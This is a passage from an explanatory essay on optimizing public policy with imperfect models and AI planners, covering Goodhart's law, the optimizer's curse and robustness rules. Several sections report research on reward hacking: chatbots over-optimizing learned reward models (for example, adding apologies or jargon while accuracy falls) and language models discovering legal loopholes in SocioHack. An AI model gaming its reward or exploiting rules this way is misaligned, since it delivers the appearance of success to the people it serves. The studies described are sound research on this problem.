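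One source of error is regularization, a standard technique that shrinks a model's estimates to keep it from fitting random noise. Suppose education improves people's job prospects equally in cities A and B, but nearly everyone in the data lives in B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether education helps everywhere or only in B, and a common form of regularization splits the estimated effect equally between a general effect and one specific to B. The model therefore predicts that education matters half as much in A, so less educated people should do better there. A search for the best placements sends them to A and reports a gain, although the city makes no difference.

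The model is accurate for almost everyone in the data because almost everyone lives in city B. Its form is also correct, since it allows the city to make no difference. The mistake would disappear with unlimited data.

A safer check uses only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. With 43 locations, few refugees qualify, so the estimate is very noisy. The simulation shows that the original method could not distinguish a large gain from none. It doesn't show that the real algorithms fail, and the designers of one have since produced estimates of this safer kind to support their claimed gains. Bastani and colleagues also reviewed 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized a decision using an estimated model. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's own predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose and evaluate the policy.

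### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. The table gives a policy example of each.

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
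|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores tend to include favourable errors | A ministry funds the job-training scheme with the best trial result, but part of that result was luck |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at extreme values | A model fitted to small rises in the minimum wage recommends tripling it |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal | Children with more books at home do better at school, so a government posts books to every family, but most of the difference came from parents' education |
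| Adversarial | People with other aims adapt to the measure | A regulator sets a minimum capital reserve, and banks rearrange their accounts to meet it without becoming safer |

The optimizer's curse is a regressional failure, and the straight line is an extremal failure caused by too simple a formula. Extremal failures can also happen because the process itself changes. For example, deaths in an epidemic may rise in proportion to infections until the hospitals are full, then rise much faster. A model fitted to the earlier months could be exactly right about them and still underestimate deaths after the hospitals fill.

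Causal failures don't require a misunderstanding either. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. The Lucas critique is closest to this variant.

Adversarial failures are the hardest to find in old data, because nobody had a reason to manipulate the measure before anything depended on it. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

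### When the score leaves something out

The welfare function can also be wrong because it omits something people value. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) examines when maximizing such a function does harm, building on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. According to the theorem, if resources are limited and everything of value uses some of them, fully maximizing the function's score pushes everything it omits to the lowest possible level. If an omitted good stayed above that level, some of the resources it used could be moved to raise the score.

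In one of his examples, true welfare is x + y, and resources allow any combination with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Let x be income and y be leisure, neither of which can fall below zero. Neth's examples are happiness and beauty. The best combination is about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. A search that counts only income ends with 4.25 of income and no leisure.

Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. A society that starts with 3 of each good falls from 6 to 4.25, while one that starts with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore adds the condition that some omitted good is now above its minimum and that losing it entirely would leave society worse off no matter what else improved. This condition seems plausible for a government that maximizes GDP and ignores clean air.

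The theorem describes only where the search ends, so a government that pursues GDP for a few years may still do good. The theorem's assumption about resources is also doubtful for some goods. Better health, for example, can make people more productive and so recover some of the resources spent on it.

### Why welfare can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimizing an imperfect score often helps at first. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The researchers represent each way the program could behave as a point, whose coordinates give how often the program takes each action in each situation. Together, these points form a solid with flat sides.

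On this map, the true reward rises fastest in one direction and the imperfect reward in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the imperfect reward's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a side of the solid and must turn to follow it. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, in which case the true reward falls.

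The same thing can happen with two public programmes. Let x be extra spending on vaccination and y extra spending on a screening test. The true effect on welfare is 2x − y, because the test leads to needless treatment, but a model predicts 2x + y. Vaccine supply limits x to 2, and the screening budget limits y to 4. The model's score rises fastest if x grows twice as fast as y.

| Stage of the search | x | y | Model's score | True welfare |
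|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccine supply runs out | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Screening budget runs out | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

While both programmes can grow, the benefit of vaccination outweighs the harm from screening. Once vaccination can grow no further, the search can raise the score only by expanding screening, and the added harm cancels all the earlier gains.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of true and imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, such as a grid that a program moves around. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the program optimized the imperfect one. The fall was less likely when the two rewards were more similar. That percentage is weak evidence about economic policy, where welfare rarely has such a simple structure. But the experiments show that optimizing a score can help up to a point and do harm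 beyond it, even when nobody tries to manipulate the score.

### Rare errors and wide searches

Nobody may know where that point is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make this the centre of an argument about general-purpose AI:

1. Developers can't write down everything they want, so any formal objective differs from their real goal.
2. Training adds more errors, because data, models and computing power are all limited.
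3. If extreme errors are more common than extreme benefits, a strong enough search mostly selects errors, and it may make the real outcome worse.
4. Since nobody can write down the real goal, nobody can measure how common extreme errors are or predict when further optimization will start to do harm.
5. Developers should therefore limit optimization in advance.

Extending the earlier example shows how premise 3 could apply to policy. Suppose one policy in 10,000 would cause a banking crisis that the model cannot represent. Such a policy has a true effect of −3, but the model scores it at 10. As before, the true effects of all other policies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.

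| Policies searched | Average winning score | Average true effect of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | −1.6 |

Officials would see only the winning scores, which keep improving. If they first tested the model on 100 policies chosen at random, they would have about a 1% chance of including one that causes a crisis. Shrinking the scores would not help, because multiplying them all by 0.2 leaves the same policy ranked first.

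The mathematical results behind premise 3 cover particular families of probability distributions. In some of these families, large benefits are common enough for optimization to remain useful. Maier and colleagues judge, but do not prove, that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

Premise 4 is also too strong for many public policies. Officials can measure some of what matters, such as employment, deaths and bank failures, and the harm some policies could do is obviously limited. Cutting a tariff on umbrellas by one percentage point won't cause a banking crisis, whatever a model predicts. The argument is much stronger for a search that can redesign the whole tax system.

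### Over-optimization of learned reward models

AI developers have measured this problem directly while training chatbots. They ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's role is similar to that of a learned welfare function, but it scores answers instead of social outcomes.

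In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as this training continues. They used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model against the imitations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to √K, where K measures how far the language model had moved from its starting behaviour, so quadrupling K roughly doubled the early gain. The score later fell. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data.

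Recent experiments found similar patterns with other kinds of score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions using scores from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. They also tracked a separate gold score on harder questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training score had reached 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

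*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a faster decline in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger test of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

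Chatbots trained with a reward model can raise their scores by copying features that merely tend to accompany good answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A chatbot can easily add apologies without improving the rest of the answer.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines when developers train a chatbot directly on people's preferences.

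The researchers could see a peak in these experiments because they had a second, more trusted score to check at every step. Even that score is only a substitute for what people want. Governments have no comparable score for social welfare, and the results of a policy may take years to appear. We also can't assume that declines in economic policy would be the same size, since a chatbot can change its wording in far more ways than a government can change a tax rate.

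### When optimizing is safer

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that the real outcome may rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the model's errors.

An error shared by every policy leaves the ranking intact, so errors that are mostly shared do less harm. Return to the 100 policies whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose that 90% of the error variance is common to all of them. This might happen if the model is too optimistic about economic growth under every policy. Each score is as inaccurate as before, but comparisons between policies are much better. The shrinkage factor for those comparisons is

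0.25/(0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71

and the winner delivers about 1.06 instead of 0.56. The best policy available would deliver about 1.25.

The choice is also safer when the policies' true values differ widely. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulations, varied the gap between the true values of three options scored with independent errors of standard deviation 1.

| Gap between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
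|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Shrinkage can correct the predicted gain when the options are close, but it can't correct the error from assuming a straight line. The line's predictions have almost no random error, so the shrinkage formula would barely change them. Even if an economist halved every prediction, x = 3 would still score highest. To find the mistake, the economist would need evidence about larger policies or a reason to expect a curve.

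When a government chooses among three policies that other countries have tried for years, optimization has few errors to select from, but it has many more when the government sets a tariff schedule. Suppose the schedule covers 1,000 products, with ten possible rates for each, and none of these choices affects welfare. A model estimates the effect of each rate with an independent error, typically about £1 million. For a schedule chosen at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about £32 million. If an AI system picks the best-scoring rate for every product, the errors add up to a predicted gain of about £1.5 billion, although the true gain is zero.

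## Whether models learned by AI avoid the old failures

Several teams have let an AI system search for the best policy in a simulated society, much as the proposal for AI-based policy-making recommends. Learning has made the simulated people in some of these systems better at adapting to new policies. It has done much less to make up for mechanisms that designers leave out, and it can't determine which welfare function to use. In all but one of these projects, the researchers scored the chosen policies only in a simulator.

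### An AI planner that sets taxes

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a game in which simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Each worker learns by trial and error how to earn more without working too hard. A planner, which also learns by trial and error, sets the income tax rate for each bracket, and the same bracket rates apply to all workers.

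The planner's welfare score is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total amount of money earned. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one person has everything. If researchers measure it with the Gini index, the usual measure of inequality, the score for n people works out as

equality × productivity = sum over i of xᵢ · 2(n − i)/(n − 1)

where xᵢ is the income of the i-th poorest person. With four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so an extra dollar for the richest person adds nothing to the score. Many people would reject those weights if they saw them written out, although "equality times productivity" sounds neutral.

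In simulation, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the next best system, which used a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner set a higher top tax rate than the other systems and gave larger net subsidies to people with low incomes. Its taxes still performed well even though some workers learned to reduce their tax by moving income between tax periods.

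Zheng and colleagues then tested the taxes on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned real money in the experiment. The AI's taxes and the Saez taxes achieved a similar trade-off, so most of the 16% advantage disappeared, but the AI's taxes did better on a second measure, which gives more weight to people with lower incomes.

This is still the best check on any of these systems, because real people decided how to respond. It tested whether the simulated workers behaved like people playing the game, but not whether the game resembles an economy with banks, schools and pensions.

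A later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) also tested the method in very simple economies where theory provides the right answer, and the planner found it. That is good evidence that the search works. A data-driven follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies in the real world.

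### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to play 100 workers, whose skills are drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Each worker has a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success.

Each worker chooses how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. The planner, also a language model, sets a rate for each of the seven US federal tax brackets and can change each rate by up to 20 points at a time. The government divides the revenue equally. The welfare score is

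W = sum over i of uᵢ/zᵢ

where uᵢ is a worker's utility and zᵢ is the worker's income before tax. The utility of someone who earns $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as that of someone who earns $200,000.

In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the actual US rates. When the researchers tried small changes to the planner's taxes and kept the best, the gain rose to 114%. They report no test on real people.

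The 93% is hard to interpret because workers lose utility when the language model judges them dissatisfied with their taxes. Under the chosen penalty, a mismatch in a single bracket halves a worker's utility. Part of the gain may mean only that the new taxes suited the opinions in the biographies.

The score also has a flaw that a planner could exploit. Suppose a worker has a utility of 100 at an income of 50, and a tax rise makes them work less, leaving them with a utility of 80 at an income of 25. The worker is worse off, but their contribution to W rises from 2 to 3.2. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiments, so the planner probably did not exploit this flaw, but a more thorough search might find it.

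### Learning how a population responds

These planners need a very large number of trials, and a government cannot try thousands of tax systems on its citizens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, try to reduce that number by learning a model of the population:

1. The planner tries some policies and records what happens.
2. A neural network uses the records to infer each person's hidden traits, such as skill, and learns to predict what will happen next under a given policy.
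3. The planner practises on this learned model, which costs almost nothing.
4. It returns to the population with better policies, and the new records improve the model.

The researchers tested the method on three problems. The planner chose sites for five facilities used by eight residents, reorganized teams of workers, and set taxes for four workers in the AI Economist game. The welfare score in the tax game was again equality times productivity.

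The method reached higher final scores than its rivals and needed fewer trials. In the tax game, it matched the productivity of a planner with no learned model and made incomes more equal. A rival method with a less accurate learned model raised equality, but productivity fell sharply. The more accurate model led to the better policy, which supports the case for better models. But every test used a simulated population, so the results do not show that the method could learn how real people respond.

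### What an economic world model would learn

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more ambitious goal, which is to give an AI agent an internal model of an economy that it can use to try out policies before acting. Ideally, this economic world model would learn from data how households, firms, banks and governments make decisions, and how those decisions change the economy. Its simulated histories should match real ones as closely as possible.

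In the first version, a neural network learned only how US households change their spending and working hours, using survey data for 2014 to 2018. The rest of the model is equations from economic theory, with parameters tuned to national data for 2015 to 2019. The researchers found it too difficult to learn the whole economy from scratch.

One proposal sets three levels of success for a model. The model should first do as well as an established economic model, then reproduce real data, and finally explain the mechanisms with support from independent evidence. Its results are compared with data on individuals, groups and the whole economy, but for untried policies they can be compared only with the results of other models.

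The network reproduced the overall distribution of household spending well, with an overlap of 95% from 2020 to 2024. It was much worse at predicting how individual households changed. On a scale where always guessing the average change gives an error of about 1, the network's error was 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours, so it explained about 22% and 11% of the variation. No model could explain all of the variation, because surveys are noisy.

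The model's forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. This is a modest achievement, because each forecast started from the previous year's data and the US economy usually grows by only 2% or 3% a year. In a longer forecast from 2014, the model did not predict the fall in output in 2020. Its errors for output growth from 2020 to 2024 were about the same as those of a model that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999, though its forecasts of the level of output were more accurate than those of Gertler's model.

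The tuning illustrates the optimizer's curse. The researchers tried hundreds of parameter combinations, kept the best, and measured how much it reduced the model's error.

| Test | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Simulations used in the search, 2015–2019 | 45% |
| New simulations of the same years | 33% |
| New simulations of 2020–2025 | 17% |

The improvement was real but less than half as large in later years, when the pandemic also made the economy harder to predict.

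Better forecasts did not establish what effect a policy would have. When Mi and colleagues simulated a government that borrows heavily in the early years, their model predicted that output would rise by 0.1%, while Gertler's predicted a fall of 0.5%. They acknowledge that the comparison can't show which prediction is right.

They then let a language model test tax policies in the economic world model before choosing one. When the goal was GDP, it chose generally lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when the language model chose taxes without testing them. They used the same world model to choose the policy and to score it, as in many of the papers that Bastani and colleagues reviewed. The gain came mainly from a 13% rise in hours worked, and the household network's least accurate predictions are of changes in individual hours.

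### An optimum that the designer did not predict

A search can also reveal a problem in the welfare function. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a score for policies on automation:

HUF = A × W × E

A is agency, which falls if wages no longer cover living costs. W is wellbeing, which rises with free time, and E is economic stability. In the simulation, a government, an industry and a population choose how much work to automate and how much of the benefit to redistribute.

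Kandasamy derived the best level of automation mathematically and tested agents that followed the formula. In a version resembling the United States, these agents scored about 1.05 to 1.15. Kandasamy then trained other agents to raise the score by trial and error, without giving them the formula. Those agents scored about 1.4 to 1.7 by automating 30 to 40 hours of work a week, and their choices typically differed from the formula's by 23 hours.

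The extra free time raised W above 2, while A fell to about 0.7 because real wages were below a living wage. The product was still high, at 1.54 (2.2 × 0.7 × 1). Kandasamy had multiplied the three parts so that a very low value for one would pull down the whole score, but 0.7 was not low enough to do that.

The problem appeared in a small artificial economy, so no real person lost wages. Kandasamy recommends enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. The fault was easy to diagnose because the score has three visible parts. If a neural network had learned a single welfare number from data, its designers might have seen only that this number had risen by almost half.

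### How closely simulated people match real ones

All these systems depend on how well simulated people predict what real people will do. One approach is to build a digital twin, a language model that receives detailed information about a person and answers questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins in 19 new preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

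Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared the twins with models that had less information. An accuracy of 1 means every answer was exactly right.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
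| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The detailed answers helped the twins distinguish between people but made almost no difference to accuracy. The twins' responses were also more rational than those of real people and tended to follow stereotypes.

On a typical question, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. A random sample of eight to ten people would be about as accurate. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they share the same error.

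Earlier results were better. According to Peng and colleagues, one team built twins from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Another team reached 88% with the set of twins that Peng and colleagues later used. But those studies relied on well-known questions that the language models may have seen in training. In the second study, the twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and these effects matter more for policy than the survey answers do.

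*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports better results with decision models, a new type of AI that gives a probability for each available choice instead of writing text. The paper compares ten of these with eight language models on a US spending survey, several economic games and a field experiment on job choices.

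The four leading decision models matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in all three settings. On the spending survey, all but two of the language models did worse than a model that gave every answer equal probability. The language models were better at picking the most common human choice in the games.

In the field experiment, people applying for a call-centre job chose between two versions of it with different pay and working conditions. As the pay gap changed, applicants shifted gradually from one version to the other. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models tended to switch all at once.

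The difference matters when someone optimizes a policy. Suppose a government offers grants for home insulation, valuing each insulated home at £4,000 and counting the grant as a cost. Real households vary in how large a grant they need, but the simulated ones all accept once it reaches £3,000.

| Grant | Real take-up | Real net benefit per household | Simulated take-up | Simulated net benefit per household |
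|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 20% | £600 | 0% | £0 |
| £2,000 | 40% | £800 | 0% | £0 |
| £3,000 | 60% | £600 | 100% | £1,000 |
| £4,000 | 80% | £0 | 100% | £0 |

The simulated households have the right typical response, yet the search picks £3,000 instead of £2,000 and overestimates the benefit.

Even the leading decision models failed to reproduce the inattention in the field experiment. Between 25% and 30% of the real applicants paid no attention and chose at random, and Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the results. Most of the models showed almost no inattention, so a simulation could overestimate how many people would notice and claim a new tax credit.

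Saxena and colleagues also warn that the experiment, published in 2017, may have been in the models' training data. They cite more encouraging evidence from a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and others, in which language models accurately predicted the effects found in experiments published after the models' training ended. This is the most relevant success so far, because the models predicted effects and could not have memorized the results. But predicting the result of an experiment is easier than predicting how a country will respond to ten years of a new tax.

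### Trained models find loopholes in rules

Real people and companies also look for ways around a policy, and AI could help them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments with rules on subjects such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two of them use real rules without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 are those same environments rewritten as stories about invented worlds.

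Each round of training works as follows:

1. A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and proposes a plan for getting a high score. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model works out what the plan would achieve and scores it.
3. Training makes high-scoring plans more likely.
4. The system adds a rule against each successful loophole, and the next round begins.

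In the environments based on real rules, the trained model rediscovered loopholes behind 61% of the historical amendments. About 91% of the strategies it found matched a real loophole. In a simulation of airline pricing, its strategy was to buy a cheaper ticket that continues past the traveller's real destination, take only hand luggage, and leave the airport at the stopover.

Training was not the only cause. When the researchers sampled many plans from the untrained model, those plans still included 54% of the real loopholes. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, 61% to 52%. The text that language models learn from may also have described the real loopholes, though that can't explain the models' success in the invented worlds.

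Another language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole. Its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, but it may have matched broad strategies too readily. It counted the airline plan as a match for nine of the ten amendments. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence that this kind of behaviour can arise, and don't claim to measure the economic damage it would do.

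Making the penalties up to 20 times as large delayed the model's first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found. When asked to review its own strategies, the model identified only 37% of the loopholes.

A welfare model whose simulated citizens never search for loopholes will probably overrate policies that are easy to exploit. Simulating that search could also help a government test a draft law before adopting it. Finding even half of the loopholes in advance would be valuable, although new ones kept appearing when the search continued for 100 rounds.

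### Missing mechanisms

Learning reduces this failure if the missing mechanism has left traces in the data. For example, the household network in the economic world model may have learned the effects of borrowing limits that nobody wrote into it. But people still choose the structure around the learned parts. In that model, the labour market always clears, which rules out lasting unemployment just as the UK trade officials' assumption did. Workers' skills never change in the LLM Economist, so its planner can't find a policy that works by helping people train.

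Fitting a model to data can also hide a missing mechanism. Suppose a tax rise reduces spending by 2%, half because people have less money and half because banks lend less. A model without banks will attribute the whole 2% to lower incomes. It will correctly predict the effect of a similar tax rise. But if the government also guarantees bank loans, spending will fall by only 1%, and the model will still predict 2%.

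### Changed behaviour

AI has made the most progress on this failure. The simulated workers in the AI Economist learn new behaviour whenever taxes change, including ways to avoid tax that the researchers did not program. Saxena and colleagues argue that AI agents can also respond to policies that hand-written rules do not cover. Both approaches partly answer the Lucas critique.

Some learned models don't adapt in this way. Mi and colleagues trained their household network on behaviour from 2014 to 2018 and kept it fixed while the language model tried new taxes. The network's predictions can change when a household's income changes, but the relationship it learned between income and working hours stays the same, so it is open to the same objection as the equations that Lucas criticized. The researchers say that their tests of household behaviour do not identify cause and effect.

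An agent trained to maximize its own reward may respond to a tax change faster and more completely than people do. The older evidence collected by Ericsson and Irons and the example of the inattentive job applicants both suggest that much real behaviour stays stable when policy changes. Models with learning agents therefore reduce the old error of understating how much people adapt, but they may overstate it instead.

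### Dependence on few data

Learned models do have more data on individual behaviour. The household network learned about spending from more than 32,000 pairs of interviews. A sample this large also protects against an error like the Uzbek figures in the Kotz study, because one bad household record among thousands has little influence.

Despite the large number of households, the data contain little evidence about the effects of national policies. The households all lived in one country over the same five years, and most faced the same changes in federal tax law. The researchers tuned the rest of the simulated economy to just five years of national data.

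Simulated people don't fill this gap, however cheap they become, because they all share one model's mistakes and so add little independent evidence. Saxena and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 people over 50 periods would cost between $3 and $9 with the cheapest leading decision model.

### Contested welfare weights

Learning doesn't remove this failure, because people still chose the welfare function in every system described here, and that choice can reverse the recommended policy. When Mi and colleagues changed the goal from GDP to social welfare, the language model switched from lower income taxes to higher and more progressive ones. Simulated welfare rose by 34% in the final year, while GDP fell by 11%.

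Learning the weights from people's choices would not settle whose choices count, just as it did not for the discount rate in DICE. Karten and colleagues ran a version of their simulation in which workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and kept the third about 25% worse off. A welfare function trained only to predict the majority's vote would give that arrangement a high score.

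## What limits on optimization achieve

People who favour limited use of models claim that a government can safely use an imperfect model if it does not fully maximize the welfare the model predicts. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit optimization, each of which gives up some of the predicted gain to protect against a particular kind of error. Most require a number that the model cannot supply, such as how large its prediction errors might be.

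### A smaller dose

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how strongly a policymaker should act when the effect of acting is uncertain. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from Australia's central bank, sets out his model, in which the policymaker has one instrument and tries to minimize the squared miss from a target.

Let g be the gap to close and x the amount of policy. Each unit of policy closes b of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of s. If other shocks are unrelated to the policy's effect, the expected squared miss is

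(g − bx)² + s²x² + variance of other shocks

This is smallest where b(g − bx) = s²x, which gives

x = (g/b) × 1/(1 + (s/b)²)

A policymaker who knew the effect exactly would choose g/b. The second factor is the share of that full dose to use under uncertainty. In Kalchbrenner's example, s/b was 0.5 and the share was 80%. For a gap of 10, ignoring other shocks, the formula gives:

| s/b | Best share of the full dose | Squared miss with no action | With the full dose | With the best dose |
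|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 | 400 | 80 |

When s equals b, the full dose is as bad as doing nothing, while half the dose halves the expected squared miss but leaves part of the gap open on average. Other shocks do not affect the dose, so a minister who cannot forecast next year's economy but knows what a tax cut would add to it has no reason under this rule to choose a smaller cut.

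Central bankers like the rule that policymakers should act less forcefully when they are unsure how strong a policy's effects will be. Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, recommending "a somewhat smaller dose" of any medicine whose strength is unknown. But the rule covers only uncertainty about the strength of a policy's effects. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* finds that other kinds of uncertainty can justify a more forceful response.

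Doubt about how long inflation will last is one of these, according to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), which traces the result to work by Roger Craine in 1979. Suppose inflation is 3 points above target. A central bank can remove x points now at a cost of x², and a share r of the remaining inflation persists into next year. The total loss is

x² + (3 − x)² + r²(3 − x)²

If r is certain to be 0.5, the best x is about 1.67. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its average is still 0.5, but the average of r² doubles and the best x rises to 1.8. The bank acts more strongly because persistent inflation does disproportionate harm.

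Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) show that a smaller policy response makes sense if expected inflation stays fixed, but that a central bank known to act cautiously pushes expectations away from its target. If the bank always removes half of any excess inflation, the same 3 points of excess would leave 1.5. But if people foresee the remainder and half of it feeds into prices, the excess grows to 4 points and the remainder to 2.

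Brainard's rule gives little protection against a model with the wrong form. An economist who estimated s from the straight line fitted to small policies would barely reduce the dose, just as shrinkage would barely change that line's predictions.

### A smaller set of policies

Restricting the search to familiar policies does help with the straight line. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, prove a bound that shows why. They study problems such as seating pupils in pairs to improve their grades. A school can pair up a class of 20 in about 655 million ways, so it has to rely on a model to compare most of them.

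Their bound follows in three steps. Let Δ be the largest error that the model makes for any policy in the search.

1. The truly best policy scores at least its true value minus Δ.
2. The policy that the search picks scores at least as high as that.
3. Its true value is at least its score minus Δ, so it falls short of the best policy by at most 2Δ.

A narrower search can reduce Δ, as the straight line shows:

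| Largest policy allowed | Largest error, Δ | Guaranteed maximum loss, 2Δ | Actual loss against the best allowed policy | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 7.8 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The guarantee is loose, and an official could not calculate it without knowing the true welfare of each policy. It still gives a reason for the penalty that Craine and colleagues put on unusual settings. Narrowing the search loses little welfare in the straight-line example, where a limit of 0.5 yields 0.125 less than a limit of 1.

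The cap on policy change that Zhang and colleagues propose works the same way, but only if the starting point stays fixed or the government refits the line as it goes. If officials allow a change of 0.5 in each round and never refit, they reach x = 3 in six rounds.

### Choosing by the worst case

Officials who have several plausible models can choose the policy whose worst score is highest. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version that starts from a single reference model. The planner imagines an opponent who changes the model to make the policy fail, and looks for the policy p that gives the highest value of

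minimum over models m of [expected welfare of p under m + κ × distance of m from the reference model]

A larger κ penalizes the opponent more for moving far from the reference model, so the planner relies more on that model and prepares for smaller errors.

Choosing the policy that does best in the worst case sometimes requires stronger action. Marc Giannoni found that it can call for larger changes in interest rates, because in his model's worst case a weak response left inflation unchecked.

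Chen and You note that if the true model is in the set, the rule guarantees that the chosen policy's true welfare is at least as high as its worst score. This guarantee no longer holds if every model shares an error, such as the assumption that displaced workers always find new jobs.

It also matters who picks the models. Here are the three climate policies from the earlier example, with a fourth damage function added in which warming does almost no harm:

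| Policy | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Worst of these three | Almost none | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 14 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With three functions, the rule picks B. Adding a fourth makes it pick C, which is worse than B in every other case. An industry that wanted to block B would only need to get one extreme model into the set.

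Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score can also mean rejecting a very good policy for a small weakness. A policy scoring 15, 14 and 4 under the first three functions would lose to B, because its worst score is 4 and B's is 5. Some economists prefer to minimize the largest regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a given model. With all four functions, minimizing the largest regret means choosing A, so the decision depends on the rule as well as the models.

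### Robust planning on the Colorado River

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed robust decision making, which measures how often each plan does well enough and identifies what makes it fail. The US government recently used methods of this kind in planning for the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven states and Mexico. The river's current operating rules expire in 2026, and hydrologists disagree about how likely different amounts of future rain and snow are.

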